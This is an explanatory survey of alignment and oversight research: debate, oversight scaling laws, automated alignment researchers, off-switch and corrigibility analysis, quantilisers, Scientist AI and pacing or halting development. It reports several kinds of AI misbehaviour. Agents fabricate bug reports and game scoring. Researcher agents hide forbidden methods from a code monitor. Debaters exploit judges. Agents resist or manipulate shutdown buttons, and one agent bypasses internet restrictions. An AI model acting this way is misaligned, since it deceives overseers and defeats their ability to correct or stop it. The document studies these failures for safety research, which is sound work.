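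To test this, the researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning, had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, start each one, and stopped it at a random point. In some cases it had already done something wrong, such as disabling part of a program to silence a failing test. They then gave Haiku 20 principles from the constitution and a question, for example "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and had it write a few paragraphs in reply. Finally, they trained Haiku to write the same reply without the principles. The training never rewarded or demonstrated good conduct in the tasks themselves.

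The researchers tested Haiku without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up, and Haiku had to write the progress report. In 100 role-plays, Haiku's instructions contained a hidden agenda, such as promoting traditional remedies over evidence-based medicine, and a user asked an innocent question. Another model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

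The researchers also used the lens to find words about ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "transparent", that had become more active inside the model. They suppressed the corresponding directions (176 for the first test and 63 for the second) and retested the model.

| Test | Before training | Before training, words suppressed | After training | After training, words suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
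| Progress reports | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden agendas | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Suppressing the 63 words removed nearly all of the improvement on the progress reports and did not affect the original model. This is good evidence that the training worked by making Haiku consider honesty while it wrote. The result for hidden agendas is weaker than it looks, because suppression also made the original model worse. The trained model still scored 0.25 better than the original with the words suppressed, compared with 0.33 without suppression, so most of that benefit must have come from something other than those words.

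The method can teach only principles that the model can already apply, since Haiku wrote the reflections itself. It may also fail when a model's behaviour doesn't match what it says. When Jose and Stastny trained a model to speak well of reward hacking, cheating still made it misaligned. Two honesty tests on one model can't show that it would stay honest under a strong competing objective.

### Help for weaker judges

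All these methods need someone or something to decide which answers are good. Human raters already miss errors in fluent answers, and a superintelligent system could produce work that no person could check unaided. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems.

The best-known proposal is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei put forward in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and the verdict becomes the training score. Proponents hope that a judge who couldn't find an error could still check one that a debater points out. For example, someone who can't follow a thousand-line program may be able to see that line 612 divides by zero.

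The latest large experiment found that debate helped people more than it helped weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

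Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%. The judges started below that because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken view of the subject. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge then approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, which matters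 in training because each such approval rewards a mistake. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and every problem had an answer that a program could check.

The debaters in these two experiments weren't trained on the judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026 in which debaters were. Kenton's team found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells's team used a weaker judge to improve a model's mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

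Debate also gives little protection if both debaters make the same mistake or cooperate against the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a related method with two AI consultants and assumes that the judge will almost always accept an answer the consultants agree on. This assumption is reasonable when their errors are independent, but copies of one model may well share a wrong objective. Human judges can also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a loop in which tired overseers approve plans too quickly. If developers then train the system on those approvals, it learns to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage careful checking.

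### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They described each model's general ability and its skill in each role with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. An overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

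$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

If the opponent is 400 points better at the game itself, the overseer wins one time in eleven. A gap of 400 points in *general* ability can matter more or less than that, depending on the game. Engels and colleagues estimated the overseer's chances at such a gap:

| Game | What the stronger system does | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | 51.7% |
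| Mafia | Hides as the one culprit among innocent players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Hides a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do best, but its 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other three games the overseer usually loses, and its chances generally get worse as the gap widens.

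These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed. In the simplest case, skill at the game rises one point for every point of general ability. Let $g$ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and $D$ the final system's advantage over that overseer at the game. With $n$ equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

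$$\left(1 + 10^{(D - g + g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

When $g = 800$ and $D = 400$, overseeing the final system in one step succeeds 9% of the time. Using four nested steps raises the success rate to 33% because each step is much easier, and no chain can do better than about 33%. With ten steps, the success rate falls to 23% because more steps can fail.

The models in these experiments are now well out of date, and they opposed oversight only because their prompts told them to. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated the results for chains of steps, so they could not observe errors that carry over from one step to the next. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems. Encouragingly, stronger judges did better in debates, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

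A critic much more capable than the judge can help with oversight if it reports what it finds. In one of Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the critic's model could solve 62.5% of the problems by itself and the judge's only 12.5%, but nobody had told the critic to mislead the judge. Scalable oversight therefore works best when at least one of the strong systems is honest, which developers of a superintelligence could not assume.

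### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can also search for better training methods. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that automatically reduces faults such as flattery and political bias in language models. In a larger experiment in August 2026, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

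Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote up a method, and trained a small open model with it for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

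A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is low if even one of them is low. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the people. Starting the agents from a human idea did not change their results.

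Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. If chance alone moved each score by about 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. The paper also appeared under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which omits the word "reliably".

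Some of the improvement may have come with a loss of other abilities. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score, but some tried to disguise forbidden methods from the monitor that reviewed their code. None of the reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could tamper with the scoring.

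### Whether AI systems can align their successors

Companies are most interested in a model that can align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

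This result supports the optimistic view. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, each has only a slightly harder problem to solve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up when models already help to develop their successors, and an obvious answer is to use the same models for alignment research. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 that Anthropic paid the people in the study, and it can test hundreds of ideas while a person tests a few. Anthropic's agents have also outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, so they may be able to improve scalable oversight.

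The test with Opus had limits. Sonnet optimised for the same kind of audit that was then used to measure its success, and the early version had already received some training with alignment data. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The audit is also a proxy for alignment, and Jha and colleagues warn against confusing such proxies with alignment as an ideal. For example, a model that flatters users less may be just as likely to seek control.

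The UK's AI Security Institute has published the most detailed case against relying on this approach. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that it could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research. Someone has to judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that the next system is safe, and no benchmark can score that judgement. People are often wrong about such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake that leads them to deploy a misaligned superintelligence.

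Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated research to be harder to notice than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this.

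The errors may also have a common cause. Suppose ten studies find a system safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption, such as that the system didn't recognise the tests, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to 10%. Studies by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

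Mistakes would also accumulate over generations. If each model has a 95% chance of aligning the next one properly, the chance that all ten generations succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. This assumes that nobody notices and repairs a failure. People could repair an obvious one, so the case against automation depends on how many failures would stay hidden.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues cite the institute's argument, and chose measurable faults partly because an agent's errors are easier to detect on them. Current systems already do useful work on such faults, and people can check the results. The evidence doesn't support letting these systems decide whether a more capable successor is safe, because a benchmark that can distinguish 65% from 72% doesn't establish what score would be high enough.

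## Designs that do not depend on getting the objective right

Better training may improve a system's objective, but nobody can yet confirm that the objective is right. Some researchers therefore assume it will be wrong and look for designs that limit the damage or let people undo it.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Instead of a machine with a fixed objective, Russell proposes one that tries to satisfy human preferences without knowing exactly what they are. The usual model is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the person's objective but only the person knows it, so the machine has to learn about it from what the person does.

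Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used such a game in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose that a robot is about to throw out a stack of old papers. It thinks there is a 70% chance that its owner would be glad, which is worth 10, and a 30% chance that she still needs them, which is worth −20. Its three options have these expected values:

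- **Act at once:** $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$.
- **Switch itself off:** 0.
- **Wait:** $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, because the owner allows the plan only if she would be glad.

The robot gains 6 by leaving the switch alone. If $U$ is the value of the plan to a person who always decides correctly, the general formula for the gain is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

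In the example, the gain is 6, the smaller of 7 and 6. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. But the robot has a reason to wait only if it treats the owner's decision as information about what she wants, not as a random event.

The gain from waiting also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. If the owner sometimes makes the wrong decision, the robot that is 70% sure should still wait unless she is wrong more than 46% of the time, but the robot that is 99% sure should bypass her if she is wrong just 2% of the time. Bypassing a person can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. However, a superintelligent system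 might bypass adults because it considers their judgment similarly unreliable.

### When the machine's model of people is wrong

A machine that is unsure what people want can still be certain of something false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a programming error. CIRL is a kind of assistance game. In the example, a machine can take a safe action, worth 1 to people, or a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has got a plus or minus sign wrong, in which case the machine believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

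A machine with the error always takes the risky action, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It also ignores an order to shut down, which it values at 0. In 5% of cases the error coincides with the bad outcome and people lose 50. Even if they gain the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average result is $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6$, so no instructions would make the machine worth using.

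The faulty machine can learn from the person's orders only which of its two values is right, and neither is −50. Designers could give it a much wider range of possible human preferences to consider. Carey replies that reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable, so real systems will need shortcuts, and the shortcuts may contain errors too.

Carey also tries simply programming the machine to obey the shutdown order. People can then order the safe action and press the button if the machine does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the machine can reach its goal by a route on which the button doesn't work, the faulty version takes it and the losses return. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on a correct model of everything people value.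 This seems right, since people need a shutdown button most when the rest of the design has failed.

Even a machine with a correct model may bypass the switch if it has private information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has obtained a program for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the program is for. The four combinations are equally likely and have these values:

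| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$ if the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one.

Bypassing the user is harmless here and even helps her, but the result generalises in a worrying way. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by never asking the user if it already knows everything relevant that she knows. They also show that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. A superintelligent system would probably know far more than its overseers, except about what they want, and it might become good at predicting that too.

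Assistance games have become more practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) solved complex ones and produced an assistant that people judged considerably more helpful than one trained to imitate examples, and nearly as helpful as a human expert. However, the method needs a model of how people respond to the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that this model matters because what a machine should infer from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. If the model is wrong, the machine can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from an action that honestly signals what the person wants.

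### Corrigibility

A corrigible system cooperates when people try to correct it, even if its present objective gives it a reason not to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require at least four things of such a system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
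- It preserves people's ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

They want to build a system that has no reason to misbehave, instead of adding penalties to a system that does. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element. A capable system that had reasons to deceive could look for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover.

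Even a shutdown button is difficult to design. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its task if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. It can jam the button by giving up one point. If shutting down is worth 2 points, the agent expects 6 points from leaving the button alone and 9 from jamming it. If shutting down is worth 18, the agent would rather frighten people into pressing the button. An obvious solution is to give the agent, when the button is pressed, exactly what it would have expected without a press, here 10 points. Researchers call this utility indifference, because the agent then gains nothing by giving up task points to make a press more or less likely.

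Soares and colleagues found two faults in this solution. One is that the agent won't make even the smallest sacrifice to keep the button working. If it writes software for construction machinery and can save a minute by writing a version that ignores the button, it will write that version.

The other fault is that the agent can gain by getting itself shut down when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent's expected score without a press is 10, and by design it also gets 10 for a press. It therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit itself to causing damage after any bad result,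 so that people would shut it down.

Soares and colleagues were also unsure what behavior to require of the agent. An agent that protected its shutdown button above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking it. Shutdown is hard to define, too. An agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its machinery immediately, but making the site safe first would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days.

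Later work has clarified the problem more than it has solved it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across environments in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It proposes using several rewards in strict order, so that the agent considers its task only when choosing between equally safe actions. This avoids trading safety for task performance, but it brings back the danger that the agent will protect its shutdown button at all costs. Developers would also have to train the agent to follow that order.

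*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down. This goal is easier to specify than human welfare, and an agent that escaped its restrictions would press its own shutdown button. To get any work out of the agent, however, people would have to keep the button out of its reach, which might give it a reason to make them want to press the button.

Thorstad thinks that concern about shutdown has led researchers to solutions that reduce performance too much. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. The example shows that an agent could prefer to continue and still prefer to stop once someone tells it to. But a cleverer dog with the same preferences might learn to eat where its owner couldn't see it, and a corrigible system must not avoid requests in this way.

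### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

A quantiliser limits how hard a system pursues its objective. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by its imperfect objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Jessica Taylor's proposal.

Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in ordinary behaviour and $c(a)$ the harm it does, which can't be negative. The quantiliser gives each action in the top fraction a probability of $p(a)/q$ and every other action a probability of zero. Its expected harm is therefore

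$$\sum_{a \in \text{top } q} \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a} p(a)\,c(a).$$

The sum on the right covers all actions, so it is at least as large. It equals the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, so the quantiliser's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that amount. Nobody has to know $c$, because the bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of.

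Suppose that a system chooses a trading plan, and that one ordinary plan in a million would make a fortune by crashing the market. A system that always picks the most profitable plan will choose the crash. Assume that the profits of the other plans follow a bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations above the average:

| Fraction $q$ | Average profit | Highest possible chance of a crash |
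|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 0.1% doesn't quite double the profit, but it makes the crash up to a hundred times as likely. For a task like this, a fairly cautious system gets much of the benefit. This is a concrete way to limit optimisation, and Marklund and colleagues showed that limiting optimisation can make a poor objective useful.

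The bound is much less reassuring for tasks that people can't do. If only one ordinary plan in a trillion would cure a disease, a quantiliser needs a $q$ of about one in a trillion to have a good chance of finding it. The bound then allows a trillion times the ordinary harm.

The bound also applies to only one choice at a time. A system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster per decision has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent decisions. If harm comes only from one combination of two actions, and the system quantilises each action separately, the combination can become $1/q^2$ times as likely, or 10,000 times for $q = 1\%$. Designers could quantilise whole plans instead, but they would need a distribution of ordinary plans covering everything the system might ever do.

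*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten one, and asks where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source, but MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. According to *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the bound on expected harm holds if the objective leaves out only harms. If it also leaves out great benefits that normally balance the harms, the quantiliser may keep the harms and lose the benefits. In that case, only pure imitation of ordinary behaviour comes with a guarantee.

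Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilisers are probably not worthwhile, because they restrict a system's planning in every situation, dangerous or not. It is more positive about training that rewards each step when an overseer approves of it and makes no updates based on later results. For instance, an agent trained this way that writes its own software tests gains nothing by making them easy so that it can pass them later. But the agent may never learn a good plan if the overseer can't see the point of the early steps.

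### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to separate intelligence from the pursuit of goals. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world but doesn't try to change it. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. If an agent proposed a software update, for example, the guardrail would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the update if that probability was too high.

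Two papers from 2026 describe the design in more detail. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the central part is a Predictor, which receives information $x$ and a statement $y$ and estimates the probability that $y$ is true:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x).$$

The Predictor can answer directly or average over possible explanations from a second component, the Explainer. A separate deployment layer decides whether to release the answer, withhold it or check it against a guardrail first.

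Training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. If a predictor were rewarded for correct forecasts and people acted on them, it could earn reward by predicting a run on a bank and so frightening customers into withdrawing their money. In the new design, only the data and the Predictor's starting assumptions should determine the answer. *AI Safety* (2026) also describes a precaution against absorbing human biases and motives from text. If a company says that its product is safe, the training data record only that the company said so and leave open whether it is.

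The main objection is that a good predictor is most of an agent. Someone who wants a result can ask the Predictor how likely each available action is to produce it, and take the action with the highest answer:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; Q(\text{result} \mid a).$$

A short program could repeat this indefinitely. The Predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would pursue one very competently. The design therefore reduces unintended danger much more than the danger from people who deliberately build agents, which companies have strong commercial reasons to do. Bengio and colleagues propose using the Predictor to restrain such agents, but this works only if the agents' owners agree. For this reason, *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider system of partly independent controls.

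A guardrail also has to stop an agent that looks for ways around it. If it misses one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that searches through 5,000 different harmful plans has a 99% chance of finding at least one that gets through. Someone has to define harm and choose the threshold. This is easier than writing down everything people value, because a guardrail can refuse too much and still be safe, though it is useless if it refuses nearly everything.

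The early evidence on predictive guardrails is mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gave language-model agents predictions of their actions' consequences. Using the predictions to restrict actions could provide useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. It could also stop agents from completing their tasks, and it required considerably more computation. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not consistently make the agents safer. The paper tested guardrails in general rather than Scientist AI, for which the two papers from 2026 offer mostly theoretical arguments.

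### Safety proofs and the difficulty of modelling the world

Other researchers want mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof, or at least a bound on the probability of an unacceptable outcome.

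The theorems about verifying arbitrary systems don't rule this out, because designers could run only systems they can verify. Engineers already prove useful facts about small pieces of software. They could probably prove that a machine for making DNA never produces any sequence on a list of known dangerous ones.

Proving that the machine never produces *any* dangerous sequence would be far harder. The proof would need a model of how every possible sequence behaves in human bodies, and biologists have nothing like it. A proof about the effects of a superintelligent system would also need to cover the economy, politics and how people react to what the system tells them.

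A proof's guarantee also depends on how accurate its model is. Suppose a verifier shows that the chance of disaster is below one in a million if the model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the real chance of disaster could be as high as about 1%. A superintelligent system might also find effects that the modellers missed, much as an attacker can steal a key from a chip with mathematically secure encryption by measuring how much power the chip uses.

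Guaranteed safety is most promising for narrow systems whose surroundings people understand. Scientists could also use AI to build better models of the world, and safety proofs would at least make every assumption explicit. But people would still have to judge whether a model of the world is good enough.

### Safety cases, pacing and a halt

If none of these designs is ready, people can delay building the systems that need them. Proposals for delay differ mainly in the conditions they set for development to continue.

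In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways already write them. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

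If a safety case is required, the developer must show that a system is safe before continuing, rather than continuing until somebody finds a problem. For current models, a developer can argue that the system isn't capable enough to escape control, and can support this with tests. For a superintelligence, the developer would need evidence about the system's objective that nobody now knows how to get. A strict standard would therefore, in effect, halt development at some point, while a lax one would let developers continue without that evidence.

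Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also from September 2026, calls for slower progress rather than a stop. He proposes outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two steps would do more to slow development, but no company can take them alone.

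MIRI wants an international halt because it expects present methods to cause extinction no matter how slowly developers proceed. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably prefer pacing, which gives researchers more time and lets them study more capable models as they arrive. Pacing is worth much less if safety research doesn't advance in that time.

Competition is the most common objection to all three proposals. A company six months ahead can pause for six months before a rival catches up, but after that its pause no longer delays the most capable system. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Countries face the same problem. The objection is strong against pausing unilaterally, but it is also why supporters of pacing and halting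 want agreements that bind everyone.

Such agreements need enforcement. Frontier training uses huge data centres and specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors would have something to look for. But a limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. If a limit were a hundredth of what a dangerous system would need today, and better methods cut that requirement by two thirds every year, the limit would stop being safe after just over four years. A long halt would therefore also have to restrict some research, which is much easier to hide than a data centre. The agreements reached so far are far weaker. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors.

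Halting AI development would also delay its benefits. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if a one-year halt postponed a complete cure by a year, about ten million more people would die, or roughly 0.125% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, and ignoring AI's other effects, the halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.125 percentage points. Many people who think the overall risk is a few per cent would accept that trade if they believed a year's delay would reduce the risk at all. Critics doubt that it would, because a halt could give the lead to a developer that cheats, and governments strong enough to enforce a halt for decades could abuse that power.
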